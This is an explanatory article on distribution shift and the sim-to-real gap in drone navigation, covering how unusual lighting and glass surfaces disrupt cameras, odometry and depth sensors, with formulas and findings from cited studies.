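# Distribution shift and the sim-to-real gap in robotics and drone navigation, with lighting as a case

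## What distribution shift and the sim-to-real gap are

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and the conditions it meets in use. A camera-guided drone undergoes one if it learned to fly by day and now works at night, or if it learned in a simulator and now flies in the real world. Roboticists call the second case the sim-to-real gap. The term can refer to how far the simulator departs from reality or to how much a given robot's performance changes when it leaves the simulator, and either can be large while the other is small.

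### Why robots learn in simulation, and why they take their tests there

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move and what the robot's sensors would measure. Crashes in simulation don't damage equipment or injure people. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, that the cost of hardware, the need for human attendants and the difficulty of automation all limit real trials. Real trials also never repeat exactly, whereas a simulator can test two algorithms in the same scene, and a modern one can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. A fixed set of recorded images can't replace a simulator, because what a robot sees next depends on what it has just done. Drones that learned in simulation have beaten human champions at racing.

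Engineers use simulators both to train robots and to test them. In training, they use the simulator to produce a policy, which is the rule, often a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. The simulator can be crude as long as the policy works on the real robot. In testing, they use the simulator to support a claim about performance, for instance that a drone reaches its goal in 97 flights out of 100. Because the simulated flights replace real ones, any error in the simulator carries over into the claim.

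Li, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *FLYINGTRUST*, built a simulator-based benchmark only for the second purpose. They paired 36 quadrotor profiles, half of them real machines and half interpolated between real ones, with seven scenes, and ran navigation algorithms repeatedly through the 252 combinations. They present the benchmark as a cheap first stage that shows which pairings of algorithm and aircraft deserve a costly field trial, and say it does not replace that trial. Aljalbout and colleagues likewise consider it an open question how to make a policy's simulated score match its real one when evaluation is the goal.

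### How a drone gets from images to rotor speeds

Most autonomous drones navigate through a sequence of separate stages. Cameras, distance sensors, accelerometers and gyroscopes take readings, and state estimation calculates the drone's position, speed and orientation from them. A mapping stage records which parts of the surrounding space are occupied and which are free. A planner chooses a path through the free space that the drone can physically fly, and a controller sets the rotor speeds to keep the drone on that path.

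This arrangement lets an engineer inspect the map or the planned path after a failure, and write limits on speed and clearance directly into the planner. Its weakness is that each stage works from the output of the one before. *LNN-Fly* (2026), a paper on obstacle avoidance, lists accumulating delay and the spread of errors from stage to stage as drawbacks of modular designs.

The alternative is an end-to-end policy, in which a single network maps images to flight commands without an explicit map or position estimate. The argument for it, according to the review *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), is that hand-designed intermediate stages are bottlenecks and that a network can learn to localise, plan and steer implicitly. *SkyDreamer* (2025) describes champion-level drone-racing systems as highly specialised because they work out their position by detecting the corners of the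 racing gates, and it replaces that step with a learned mapping from pixels to actions. Unlike a modular system, an end-to-end network is hard to interpret and gives engineers no obvious place to enforce a hard safety limit. Many systems combine the two approaches, using a network for one or two stages.

In the definitions that follow, a policy is anything that takes in observations and outputs actions, whether it is one network or five programs run in sequence.

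### Distribution shift and covariate shift

Suppose a firm builds a quadrotor to inspect the outside walls of buildings. The drone measures depth with a pair of cameras and uses the modular chain described above, with a neural network as its planner. The firm trains the planner and tests the whole drone in simulation, always among matt walls in even daylight, and the drone passes every test. The firm's first customer sends it into a courtyard with glass walls on all four sides, late in the afternoon, when the sun is low.

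Let x be the input, here a camera image or depth reading, and let y be the right response to it. Training examples come from a joint distribution of x and y. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) defines a distributional shift as occurring when later examples come from a different distribution. Covariate shift is the special case in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the right response to each input, described by p(y | x), does not. The paper's example is a delivery drone whose vision model was trained on daytime images and is then used at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists causes besides weather, including faults, such as a camera that starts to produce blurred images, and biased sampling, since some conditions are too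 dangerous or expensive to record.

The low sun in the courtyard mostly fits this description. The drone should still keep clear of a wall when there is glare in the image, but the planner's makers never trained it on such images.

Glass is a harder case. In training, a reading of open space meant open space, but in the courtyard the same reading may come from a pane. This is concept shift, because the input is the same but the right response has changed. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives a parallel from traffic signals, where the same count of waiting cars can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes once traffic patterns change. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* helps explain why sensing is prone to this. It notes that covariate shift is the natural assumption where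 the input causes the output. A depth camera reverses this, since the wall produces the reading and the drone has to infer the wall from it.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a nearby wall in half of the directions the drone looks. If the walls are matt, the camera misses them 1 time in 100, and when there is no wall, it reports open space 99 times in 100. A report of open space is then wrong 1 time in 100. If the walls are glass and the camera misses them 70 times in 100, with everything else unchanged, a report of open space is wrong about 41 times in 100.

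Whether glass counts as covariate or concept shift therefore depends on what the sensor captures. If the image keeps some trace of the pane, such as a frame or a reflection, the shift is covariate, because the right response to that image was always to stop, and more training on glass could teach it. If the reading is identical to that of open air, it is concept shift, and training on that reading alone cannot teach the system to distinguish glass from air.

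An operational design domain, which is a written statement of the conditions a system is permitted to operate in, can include conditions that the training data never covered. "Daylight inspection of building exteriors" would include the courtyard, even if the training data had nothing like it. Hodge and colleagues distinguish such inputs from those outside the declared domain.

A robot's mistakes also change what it sees next, unlike those of an ordinary image classifier. A small error can carry a drone somewhere its training never covered, where another error is more likely. Ross and Bagnell quantified this in 2010 for policies that learn by copying an expert, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) recounts. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step on the expert's path, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, its extra penalty over T steps compared with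 the expert can grow as T²ε. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, T²ε is 100, the highest total penalty possible.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues define the two halves of the sim-to-real gap separately. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, and it has two main parts. Let s be the true state of the world, including the drone, and a the action that the drone takes. Let T(· | s, a) stand for the probabilities of the states that may follow. The dynamics gap is then

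G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over states and actions in the real environment. The perception gap has the same form, with the observation model O in place of T. An observation model is the relation between the true state of the world and what the sensors report:

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

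Both averages are taken over real states, so the size of the gap depends on where the drone flies. A simulator that renders matt walls accurately but glass badly has a small perception gap at most sites and a large one in the courtyard. The dynamics gap may not change there, since the drone's mass and motors are the same.

Dynamics errors come from physics that the simulator omits or gets wrong, such as turbulence, wear, or a battery whose voltage sags under load. They can be severe for very small aircraft. Zango and Lan, in their 2026 review *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*, attribute failures of drones under 50 grams to air that behaves at that scale as a more viscous fluid than the idealised flow in standard models. Aljalbout and colleagues add an actuation gap between the commands a policy issues and what the motors do. Many simulators model motors as responding instantly, but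 real motors lag. Engineers can roughly measure these errors by replaying commands from a real flight in the simulator and comparing the simulated flight path with the real one.

*Physical AI* sorts the causes a little differently. It separates an observation gap, where the simulator misrepresents what sensors report, from a distribution gap, where the training scenes leave out things the robot will meet. The distribution gap matters for the courtyard because the firm's training scenes contained no glass. Better rendering can fix an observation gap, but the planner would have been unprepared for glass without a wider choice of scenes, even if the simulator could render it perfectly.

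The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. Its basis is the expected return J(π), the total reward that policy π collects on average over a flight, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. The gap is the absolute difference between the two worlds:

G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

If return is the chance of finishing an inspection, and the drone finishes 98% of inspections in simulation and 60% in glass courtyards (invented figures again), the gap is 0.38. Because the gap is an absolute value, a drone that did better outdoors than in the simulator would also have one. Such a gap would be harmless for training, but the simulator results would be misleading as test evidence.

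A drone operator wants a high return in the real world, and a small sim-to-real gap is useful because it makes the simulated return a guide to the real one. Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of sim-to-real transfer as choosing the policy with the smallest performance gap. Taken literally, this aim is wrong, because a drone that never leaves the ground would meet it by scoring the same in simulation and reality.

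### Why a wrong simulator can suffice, and why optimisation finds its faults

No simulator reproduces the world exactly, but Aljalbout and colleagues state that successful transfer does not require it. An error matters only if it changes what the policy does, or what its actions achieve, in the places the robot visits. The colour of a simulated wall does not affect a planner that works from depth readings, and a controller that corrects its course often enough can compensate for a small error in the drone's assumed mass. Training can also make a policy more tolerant of errors, as domain randomisation does by varying the simulated world at random. According to *Physical AI*, walking robots trained entirely in simulation, with randomised physics and motor models learned from data, now routinely work on real ground without further training. Robots that handle objects usually still need some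 real data.

There is evidence that models should be tuned for good control rather than for accuracy everywhere. Aljalbout and colleagues describe work on robots that plan with a learned model of their own physics. Models that were accurate near the high-scoring behaviours gave better control than models with uniform accuracy. Guzman and colleagues tuned a controller that plans by simulating a short way ahead. It performed better with physical parameters chosen to give the best control than with the most probable ones.

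The same indifference to truth has a bad side. Training is a search for the policy with the highest simulated return, and that return is the real return plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

The search does not separate the two terms. If a thousand candidate policies would all do equally well in reality, but simulator errors favour some and penalise others, the search returns the one that the errors favour most, even if the errors average out to zero. A wider search will tend to find a policy with a larger error in its favour. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting modelling inaccuracies and corner cases of the program. For example, if simulated motors respond instantly, a drone rewarded for speed can brake later than any real drone could, and training will push it to do so.

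Engineers who try ten planners in a simulator and keep the best are running the same search by hand. *Physical AI* concludes that trials used to select a policy cannot also be used to certify it. Fresh trials in the same simulator only partly solve this problem. They remove the effect of luck in the original runs, but any error in the simulated motors or cameras recurs in every new run.

This could happen to the courtyard drone even if its simulator had no unusual fault. The simulated walls were matt, so space that looked open to the cameras nearly always was. Slowing down before each apparent opening, in case the cameras had missed something, would have delayed the simulated inspections and prevented hardly any collisions. Training for speed removes that caution, and the less cautious planner then scores higher in a test among the same matt walls.

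## How unusual light disrupts a drone's cameras and depth sensors

Low sun would spoil some of the courtyard drone's readings even if the walls were brick. Light from a surface passes through the lens and falls on the camera's pixels for a set exposure time. The camera then amplifies the signal and rounds it to a number. Each of these steps has a limit, which a camera can exceed near doorways and windows, under tree cover, or during a fast turn in a dim room.

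### Dynamic range and the lag of automatic exposure

Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and darkest light that a camera can record in one image. Engineers usually state it in decibels, as 20 log₁₀(ratio). An 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, which gives about 48 dB. According to *Bracketing Shows the Way* (Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues, 2026), the scene at a tunnel exit can reach 120 dB, a ratio of a million to one. If the camera exposes for the tunnel wall, the sky saturates (all its pixels reach the maximum value), and if it exposes for the sky, the wall goes black. Either way, the lost region has no edges or texture, and later processing cannot restore them.

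Most cameras use automatic exposure, a control loop that measures the brightness of the last image and adjusts exposure time and gain (signal amplification) for the next. The correction therefore always arrives at least one image late. Saturation adds to the delay because a pixel at its maximum value may have received slightly too much light or a thousand times too much, so it indicates the direction of the correction but not its size.

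Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues measured the effect of a sudden increase in light by driving a remote-controlled car out of a dim tunnel, from 30 lux into 80,000 lux. The car travelled at 4.3 metres per second, and the team slowed its camera to four images a second to imitate a vehicle travelling at 32 metres per second with a 30-hertz camera. With automatic exposure, the images became almost entirely saturated, and the number of confident matches between successive images fell to nearly zero for about a second, or about four images. At lower emulated speeds, automatic exposure did about as well as the team's own method.

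A drone that flies out of a dark hall at walking pace has time to adapt to the brighter light. Turning is probably riskier. At 5 radians per second, a camera with an 80-degree field of view has an entirely new scene in view after 0.28 seconds, or about eight images at 30 hertz, and that scene may be much brighter because it contains the room's only window.

### Flare, flicker, noise and blur

When the sun shines into a lens, some of its light scatters off dust and glass, spreading a haze that lowers contrast across the whole image. Some reflects between the lens elements and forms ghosts, which are bright spots that don't match anything in the scene. A ghost's position depends on the direction of the sun relative to the camera, so if the drone flies straight ahead, the ghost stays in the same place in the image while the surroundings move.

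Lamps on mains electricity often brighten and dim 100 or 120 times a second. A 1-millisecond exposure captures one moment of that cycle, so successive images can differ in brightness even when nothing in the room has changed. A rolling-shutter camera, which exposes its rows one after another, records the flicker as bright and dark bands. A 10-millisecond exposure covers a whole cycle at 100 hertz and averages out the flicker.

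Longer exposures make images less grainy in dim light. Photons arrive at random, and a pixel that collects N of them on average has a signal-to-noise ratio of about √N, so ten times the exposure improves the ratio by a factor of about 3.2. Raising the gain instead brightens the image but also amplifies the noise.

The trouble with a long exposure is that the drone moves during it. For a turning camera,

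blur in pixels ≈ f × ω × t

where f is the focal length in pixels, ω the turn rate in radians per second and t the exposure time in seconds. With a focal length of 400 pixels and a turn rate of 5 radians per second, the blur is 2 pixels at 1 millisecond and 20 pixels at 10 milliseconds. Sideways flight adds about f × v × t / Z, where v is the speed and Z the distance to the surface. At 4 metres per second past a wall 2 metres away, a 10-millisecond exposure adds 8 pixels.

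An exposure long enough to remove flicker and much of the noise can smear a corner across 20 pixels, but one short enough to keep the corner sharp may leave it too dark to detect. The tunnel team capped exposure at 5 milliseconds and let the camera increase gain when the image was still too dark.

### What happens to position tracking

Visual-inertial odometry, the usual way for a drone to track its position without satellite signals, combines camera images with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The visual part picks out distinctive points (features), finds them again in later images, and calculates the camera's motion from how they shifted. When the images fail, the position estimate relies on the inertial sensors alone and soon drifts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments*, give the standard term for this drift, in which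 a constant accelerometer error b adds a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An accelerometer error of 0.1 metres per second squared therefore puts the estimate off by 5 centimetres after one second and 1.25 metres after five.

Some programs find the same point again by comparing raw brightness. These "direct" methods assume that a point keeps its brightness from one image to the next,

I(x + u, t + 1) = I(x, t)

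where I is the brightness at a pixel, x its position and u the shift to be found. A change of exposure breaks this equation over the whole image at once unless the program corrects for it. *Benchmarking Visual Feature Representations for LiDAR-Inertial-Visual Odometry Under Challenging Conditions* (2026) examines such failures in FAST-LIVO2, a system that fuses lidar, inertial and camera data, and adds feature matching as a remedy. Zhu and colleagues make a similar diagnosis for a program called SchurVINS on legged robots underground, where the robots' own lamps light the rock very unevenly. They did not vary the lighting, though, so their explanation is plausible and untested.

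Other programs describe the patch around each point with a short code and match the codes. ORB, a widely used code, records which pixel is brighter in each of many pairs. Uniform brightening leaves the code unchanged, but saturation makes both pixels in a pair equal, and light from a new direction can reverse which one is brighter. *OTPL-VIO* (2026) reports that ORB-SLAM3, a standard tracking program that uses ORB, frequently fails on the ten illumination-change recordings in the public UMA-VI dataset.

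It is hard to compare exposure methods fairly, because nobody can repeat a walk through a forest in exactly the same light. Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, got round this by recording six exposures in quick succession throughout each trip. From these they could compute the image that any exposure method would have obtained:

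I_target = g( (t_target / t_source) × g⁻¹(I_source) )

Here g is the camera's response curve, which turns collected light into pixel values. The formula undoes the curve, scales the light to the target exposure time, and applies the curve again. On static scenes, the computed images stayed within 1.78% of real ones.

The team then ran eight exposure methods through a modified version of ORB-SLAM2 on 59 trajectories, totalling 13.4 kilometres, mostly in snowy forest. On average, the program completed 47% of the trajectories without losing track of its position. It completed 40 of the 59 with an exposure fixed at the start, 31 with conventional automatic exposure, and 12 with the worst of the published alternatives. Tracking often failed when the exposure changed abruptly, which helps explain why the fixed exposure did so well, though it was less accurate than the conventional method. A learned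 exposure controller gave the lowest position errors but completed only 27 trajectories, the team suspects because it was trained in other surroundings.

All eight methods failed on three campus trajectories with strong sun glare. On a separate 570-metre loop, which a ground robot repeated six times between morning and dusk, the eight methods together completed 27 of 48 runs.

The 47% figure can't be used to predict how drones would perform, because a person carried the cameras in a backpack on most of the trips, the computed video had fewer than four images a second, and the tracking program used no inertial sensor. Blank snow and branches hitting the lens also caused some of the failures. The comparison between the eight methods is more useful, since all of them had the same walk and light.

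The tunnel experiment also left out inertial sensors to isolate the effect on vision. With automatic exposure, two recent programs, CuVSLAM and AirSLAM, had typical errors of 9.80 and 11.04 metres over 5-metre stretches. These errors were about 70 and 23 times as large as in ordinary surroundings. ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking in every tunnel run.

Evidence from flight is weaker. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) describes a May 2017 trial in which drones had to fly from bright sun into a dimmer warehouse and back. They reached the goal in 49 of 303 runs and returned in 23. But the course also had dense scrub and a complex interior, and nobody measured how much of the failure was due to light.

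### What happens to depth measurements

To measure depth, a program on the courtyard drone finds the same spot in the images from its two side-by-side cameras and calculates the spot's distance as

Z = f × B / d

where B is the distance between the cameras and d, the disparity, is how many pixels the spot shifts between the two images. With f at 400 pixels and the cameras 10 centimetres apart, a wall 4 metres away gives a disparity of 10 pixels, and an error of one pixel moves the wall by about 0.4 metres.

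A saturated patch looks the same wherever the program tries to match it, so the depth image has a hole or an arbitrary distance there. Flare can be worse. The sun is so far away that it appears in the same direction from two parallel cameras, so a flare ghost tends to fall on nearly the same pixel in both images. The formula turns this near-zero disparity into a very large distance, and part of a nearby wall can appear as open space. Blur from a level turn runs horizontally and wipes out the vertical edges that a side-by-side pair needs.

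Many depth cameras avoid relying on natural texture by projecting infrared light. Some decode a known pattern of dots, some use the dots only as extra texture for stereo matching, and time-of-flight sensors measure how long the light takes to return. Sunlight contains the same wavelengths. Suppose a pixel collects S photons from the projector and B from the sun (this B is unrelated to the camera spacing). The signal-to-noise ratio is roughly

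S / √(S + B)

If a sensor detects 1,000 photons from its projector, its signal-to-noise ratio is about 32 in a dark room. Adding 100,000 photons of sunlight lowers the ratio to about 3 (both photon counts are invented). Subtracting the average sunlight does not help, because its random fluctuations remain. A narrower filter or a brighter projector helps, but the brighter projector draws more power. Sensors that decode the projected dot pattern lose their measurement when the dots disappear. Sensors that use the dots as texture can still match the visible texture of a brick wall in full sun, though they will struggle with smooth plaster.

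### What happens to a learned network

A network can fail even when the image has no technical fault. If shadows in its training scenes always lay at the foot of obstacles, it may have learned to steer away from shadows. The drone could then avoid open ground where a low sun casts shadows.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields*, looked for this kind of dependence in a drone policy that uses a single colour camera. They rendered images in five visual styles, which differed in texture, lighting and other properties, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the style from the features that the network extracted from each image. The classifier was right 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the features contained a great deal of information about style. This does not prove that the policy used that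 information to steer, but a policy can hardly depend on information about lighting that its features do not contain. After the team randomised the scenes' appearance and trained the network to give similar features for simulated and real images, the classifier's accuracy fell to 40%.

The resulting drone succeeded in nine of ten simulated flights and eight of ten real ones. Foliage swaying in the propellers' wash caused most of the real collisions. Huang and colleagues also flew the drone while someone switched the lights rapidly on and off, and it kept a smooth course. They don't report how many trials they ran under those conditions, so the test shows that such flight is possible but not how reliable it is.

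### What simulators leave out

Whether training or testing in simulation reveals any of these faults depends on how the simulator models its sensors. Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators built for speed, such as Gazebo Classic and early versions of MuJoCo, that treat the camera as an ideal pinhole and leave out lens flare, colour fringing and rolling-shutter distortion.

Simulators usually compute depth directly from the scene's geometry, often without adding quantisation noise or interference from ambient light. Without that interference, a simulated infrared sensor works as well in midday sun as in the dark. Many simulators also add Gaussian noise of fixed variance to their readings, so a drone trained in them gets equally clean images at midday and at dusk. Real noise varies with light, temperature, motion and surface, and errors in successive readings tend to be correlated.

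Newer simulators model the light in a scene much better. Isaac Sim traces rays through scenes with physically based materials, while CARLA and AirSim use the Unreal game engine to render realistic light and shadow. Once the light reaches the lens, the image depends on the particular camera, including its exposure controller, response curve and noise. CARLA's camera has settings for exposure adaptation, lens flare and motion blur, but someone still has to match them to the camera on the drone. If the courtyard firm renders a low sun realistically but always gives the planner a well-exposed image, its drone will never have practised recovering from an image washed out to white.

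Training in simulation does not always require a complete camera model. In *AsterNav*, Singh, Khobragade and Sanket (2026) built a drone for flight in total darkness that projects infrared dots and estimates distance from how each dot blurs. Their training images were crude, with random polygons on darkened photographs, Gaussian noise and no ray tracing. Because a cheap lens is hard to model, they photographed the dots through the real lens at known distances and pasted those photographs onto the polygons. The training images therefore contained the real camera's blur, the one optical effect the network depended on, and the network worked on the real drone without further training.

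### Sensors that tolerate difficult light, and what they cost

The usual way to widen a camera's dynamic range is to merge several exposures into one picture. On a moving drone, the exposures come from slightly different places, so the merged picture can contain doubled or misaligned edges. In the tunnel study, Gamache and colleagues kept the exposures separate. One control loop sets a short exposure that leaves only about 1% of pixels near white, another sets a long exposure that leaves about 1% near black, and a third exposure lies halfway between. The camera cycles through them continuously. When the car left the tunnel, the short exposure still recorded usable detail outside.

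A tracking program written for such sequences had a typical error of 1.10 metres over 5 metres, compared with 4.97 metres when it used automatic exposure and 2.91 metres when it used merged pictures. So far the program runs only on recorded data. The two conventional programs got markedly worse in ordinary surroundings when the exposures were fixed far apart. A drone whose inertial sensors can bridge a short blackout might also gain less than the car did.

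Event cameras have no common exposure. As Zango and Lan explain, each pixel sends a signal only when the logarithm of its brightness has changed by a set amount, and does so within microseconds. Because of the logarithm, a 20% change triggers the same response in shade as in sunlight. This design gives a wide dynamic range, little blur and low power use. But event cameras still need some light, and software written for ordinary images has to be replaced or adapted to use them. A drone hovering in front of a still scene also receives almost no data, while a flickering lamp floods it with signals.

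Thermal cameras do not need visible light because they record the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which depends on temperature. They work at night and through some smoke. Their resolution is usually much lower than an ordinary camera's, and walls and obstacles at the same temperature can merge into one grey area. The uncooled cameras that small drones can carry also respond so slowly that their images blur in fast turns, and many models freeze briefly while they recalibrate.

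Carrying a lamp is simpler. Singh and colleagues estimate that adequate lighting takes more than 10 watts, which a large inspection drone can easily supply but which is at least fifty times what Zango and Lan allow for all the electronics on a drone under 50 grams. *Saranga* (2026), a paper on palm-sized drones, adds that the lamp's own glare blinds the camera in dust or haze. The lamp also shifts every shadow in view as the drone moves. Singh and colleagues' dot projector needs far less power than a floodlight, and their drone succeeded in 95.5% of its flights in the dark, past matt black obstacles and ropes about 6 millimetres thick. Sunlight would tend to wash out the dots outdoors by day.

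In the dark, a drone can sometimes navigate by lights that are already there. In *Perception-aware Planning for Quadrotor Flight in Unknown and Feature-limited Environments* (2025), a quadrotor crossed a dark room where only some of the obstacles glowed. Its planner chose a path that kept glowing boxes in view, and its position estimate had a typical error of 0.37 metres over 19 metres of flight. This method requires no new sensor, but it restricts where the drone can go and fails if nothing is lit.

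Sensors that use sound or radio waves don't depend on visible light. The *Saranga* drone navigates by ultrasound and completed 20 of 20 flights among three large obstacles at 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon. On a course of six mixed obstacles, its success rate was about 70%. In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026), a small drone used radar to dodge a thrown basketball in all 20 flights, some in light and some in darkness. An external motion-capture system supplied the drone's position throughout, so the flights tested whether radar can detect an obstacle in the dark, but not how the drone would track its own position.

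Lidar can do both jobs. It measures distance with its own laser pulses, and Gamache and colleagues used it with inertial sensors in both of their studies as the reference for judging the cameras. Strong sunlight also adds noise to lidar, but it does not shift the whole measurement as a change of exposure does. Singh and colleagues report that such active sensors often draw tens of watts and weigh a few hundred grams, while Zango and Lan's smallest drones can lift less than 15 grams. The courtyard inspection drone could probably carry a lidar, and would then have far less trouble with the low sun. The walls would still be a problem because much of a laser pulse passes through a window pane or reflects away from the sensor.

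## Why glass and reflective surfaces defeat distance sensors

Lidar and other active optical sensors depend on surfaces scattering some of their light back to them. A brick wall does this at any angle because it scatters light in all directions. Clean glass scatters very little. Most of the light passes straight through, and most of the rest reflects in a single direction, as from a mirror (specular reflection). Unless that direction leads back to the sensor, the sensor receives almost no light from the pane itself.

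### How much light a pane reflects

The share of light that a surface reflects depends on its refractive index n, a measure of how much the material slows light. For light that arrives head-on from air, the share is

R = ((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

Ordinary glass has a refractive index of about 1.5, so each surface reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on. A pane has two surfaces and reflects about 8% in total. Clear glass absorbs little, so about 92% passes through.

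At other angles, the Fresnel equations give a separate value for each of the two polarisations of light:

R_s = ((cos θ − n cos θ′) / (cos θ + n cos θ′))²

R_p = ((n cos θ − cos θ′) / (n cos θ + cos θ′))²

Here θ is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular to the glass, and θ′ is the angle inside the glass, given by sin θ = n sin θ′. For unpolarised light, the reflected share is the average of R_s and R_p. It is only 5% per face at 45 degrees. At 70 degrees, R_s is about 30% and R_p about 4%, which averages to 17%, and at 80 degrees the average is 39%. A drone facing a window therefore sees mostly what is behind the glass, but when it flies along the façade and looks ahead, the glass beside it acts more like a mirror.

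For a sensor that supplies its own light, the direction of the reflection matters more than its strength. If a sensor at distance D from the pane sends out a ray at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reflected ray returns 2D tan α to the side of where it started. At 2 metres and 1 degree, the offset is 7 centimetres, enough to miss a small lens.

### Missing panes and phantom rooms

Suppose the courtyard drone sends a laser pulse at a window, and the pulse goes through and hits a desk 4 metres behind the glass. The desk scatters the light, and some of it returns through the pane. About 85% of the light remains after two head-on crossings of the pane, so the signal from the desk is nearly as strong as it would be without the window. The sensor reports the distance to the desk, and the mapping program marks everything in front of the desk as free, including the pane. If the room is too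 deep for any light to return, a program that treats a missing return as open space also marks the pane as free.

The reflected part of the pulse can cause a different error. Say the drone is 3 metres from the pane, and the reflected light hits a planter 5 metres from the glass on the drone's own side. The light then returns along the same path. The sensor calculates distance from the travel time, on the assumption that the light went straight:

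r = c × time / 2 = 3 + 5 = 8 metres

The sensor records the planter as 8 metres away in the direction of the window, 5 metres behind the glass. Any object in the courtyard can produce a phantom copy this way.

Scanning again from another position does not reveal that the object is a phantom, because the mirror image of a stationary object in a flat, fixed pane stays in one place as the drone moves. Phantoms can block a planner's route through a real room behind the glass that the drone could have entered through an open door. They can also cause errors in a program that tracks the drone's position by matching new scans to a map.

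### How the errors differ between sensors

A lidar pulse that hits a window can produce three echoes, from the pane, from a reflected object and from something behind the glass. Many lidars keep only two echoes per pulse, so they can miss the pane even when they receive all three, as Li, Zhao and Schwertfeger (2024) explain in *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans Through Plane Optimization*. A lidar that keeps the strongest and last echoes discards the one from the glass if the strongest comes from the reflected object. A lidar that keeps the first and last echoes retains the one from the pane, provided it is strong enough to register. In one of the paper's indoor maps, built from 187 scans of rooms with windows and a mirror, 696,138 of 6,335,959 points (about 11%) were reflections.

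Time-of-flight cameras light the whole scene at once, and one pixel may collect light that has travelled along several paths. *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019) lists mirrors and glass among the causes of this multipath interference. Many of these cameras calculate distance from the phase of flickering light, and light from different paths blends into one phase reading. If a pane 2 metres away and a wall 4 metres away return equal amounts of light to one pixel, the camera can report a surface at 3 metres, where there is nothing. *Depth Reconstruction of Translucent Objects from a Single Time-of-Flight Camera* (2018) also describes time-of-flight cameras reporting incorrect depths where other depth cameras leave holes. Holes are easier to handle because a planner can treat them as unknown.

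A stereo camera measures distance by matching texture between two images, and on clean glass the available texture comes from the room behind it or from the reflection. Which of the two is brighter depends on the light. On a sunny day, the wall opposite the window may be 50 times as bright as the room. The pane reflects 8% of the light from the wall and transmits 92% of the light from the room, so the reflection is more than four times as bright as the room seen through the glass. After dark, with the office lights on, the room is brighter. A drone in the same courtyard could therefore measure the distance to the courtyard's reflection at noon and to the desks inside at night, without detecting the glass at either time.

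Projected infrared dots do not necessarily help depth cameras. *Saranga*, a paper on an ultrasound drone, tested several sensors on obstacles 1 metre away. A RealSense D435 depth camera failed on a 3-millimetre glass pane whether its projector was on or off, and a small lidar failed too. On a plastic film 0.02 millimetres thick, the RealSense did better with the projector off. The paper suggests that with the dots on, the camera may have matched objects behind the film.

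Glass reflects nearly all ultrasound, however, because it is much denser and stiffer than air. The *Saranga* team's sonar detected the pane, the film and every other test object, with an average error of about 11 centimetres. Radar detected the pane but not the film. The drone then made 22 attempts to cross a course where it had to avoid walls of the same film, and succeeded in 17.

The drone's sonar achieved those results with a range of only 1.66 metres, which gives a drone flying at 2 metres per second 0.83 seconds before it reaches an obstacle. Propeller noise can also mask the echoes, and flat surfaces can deflect the sound. At the sonar's frequency of 53 kilohertz, the wavelength is about 6.5 millimetres, so even a fairly rough wall reflects the sound like a mirror. The team noticed that boxes with an edge or corner facing the drone deflected the beam away from it, and the drone succeeded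 less often in courses that used them. A sonar approaching a glass façade at an angle could have the same problem as a laser, though its wide beam makes it more likely that some of the sound hits the glass at a right angle.

A single colour camera doesn't measure distance, so a network has to infer the distance to glass from cues that usually accompany it, such as frames, handles and faint reflections. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlassGuard* that most of what a camera records at a pane is the scene behind it or reflected in it, so the same picture could match several depths.

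### What a simple simulator does with glass

The simplest simulated depth sensor casts a ray from the sensor's position o in direction d and returns the distance to the first surface it meets:

r = min { t > 0 : o + t d lies on a surface }

The simulator's formula has no term for material, so a window gives the same reading as a brick wall at any angle, and the simulated drone stops in front of it. As an observation model, the simulator returns the pane's true distance with probability 1, whereas a real sensor may almost never return it.

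With this ray-caster, adding windows to the courtyard drone's training scenes would mislead the planner by teaching it that its sensor always detects glass. A better simulator has to trace the transmitted and reflected light separately, then reproduce how the particular sensor selects or blends the echoes.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass*, could not render realistic camera measurements of glass in their simulator. They instead gave the planner a ready-made list of detected panes that included some deliberate mistakes. The simulated flights tested what a planner should do with uncertain detections, and only the real trials tested detection itself.

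### Finding glass with lidar alone

A pane of glass usually leaves some trace in the data, and different detection methods use different traces. *LiDAR-Based Glass Detection for Improved Occupancy Grid Mapping* (Tibebu, Roche and colleagues, 2021) uses the irregularity of the readings. Its first filter detects places where distances vary unusually between neighbouring points, and a second checks for changes in distance and echo strength before estimating the width of the glass.

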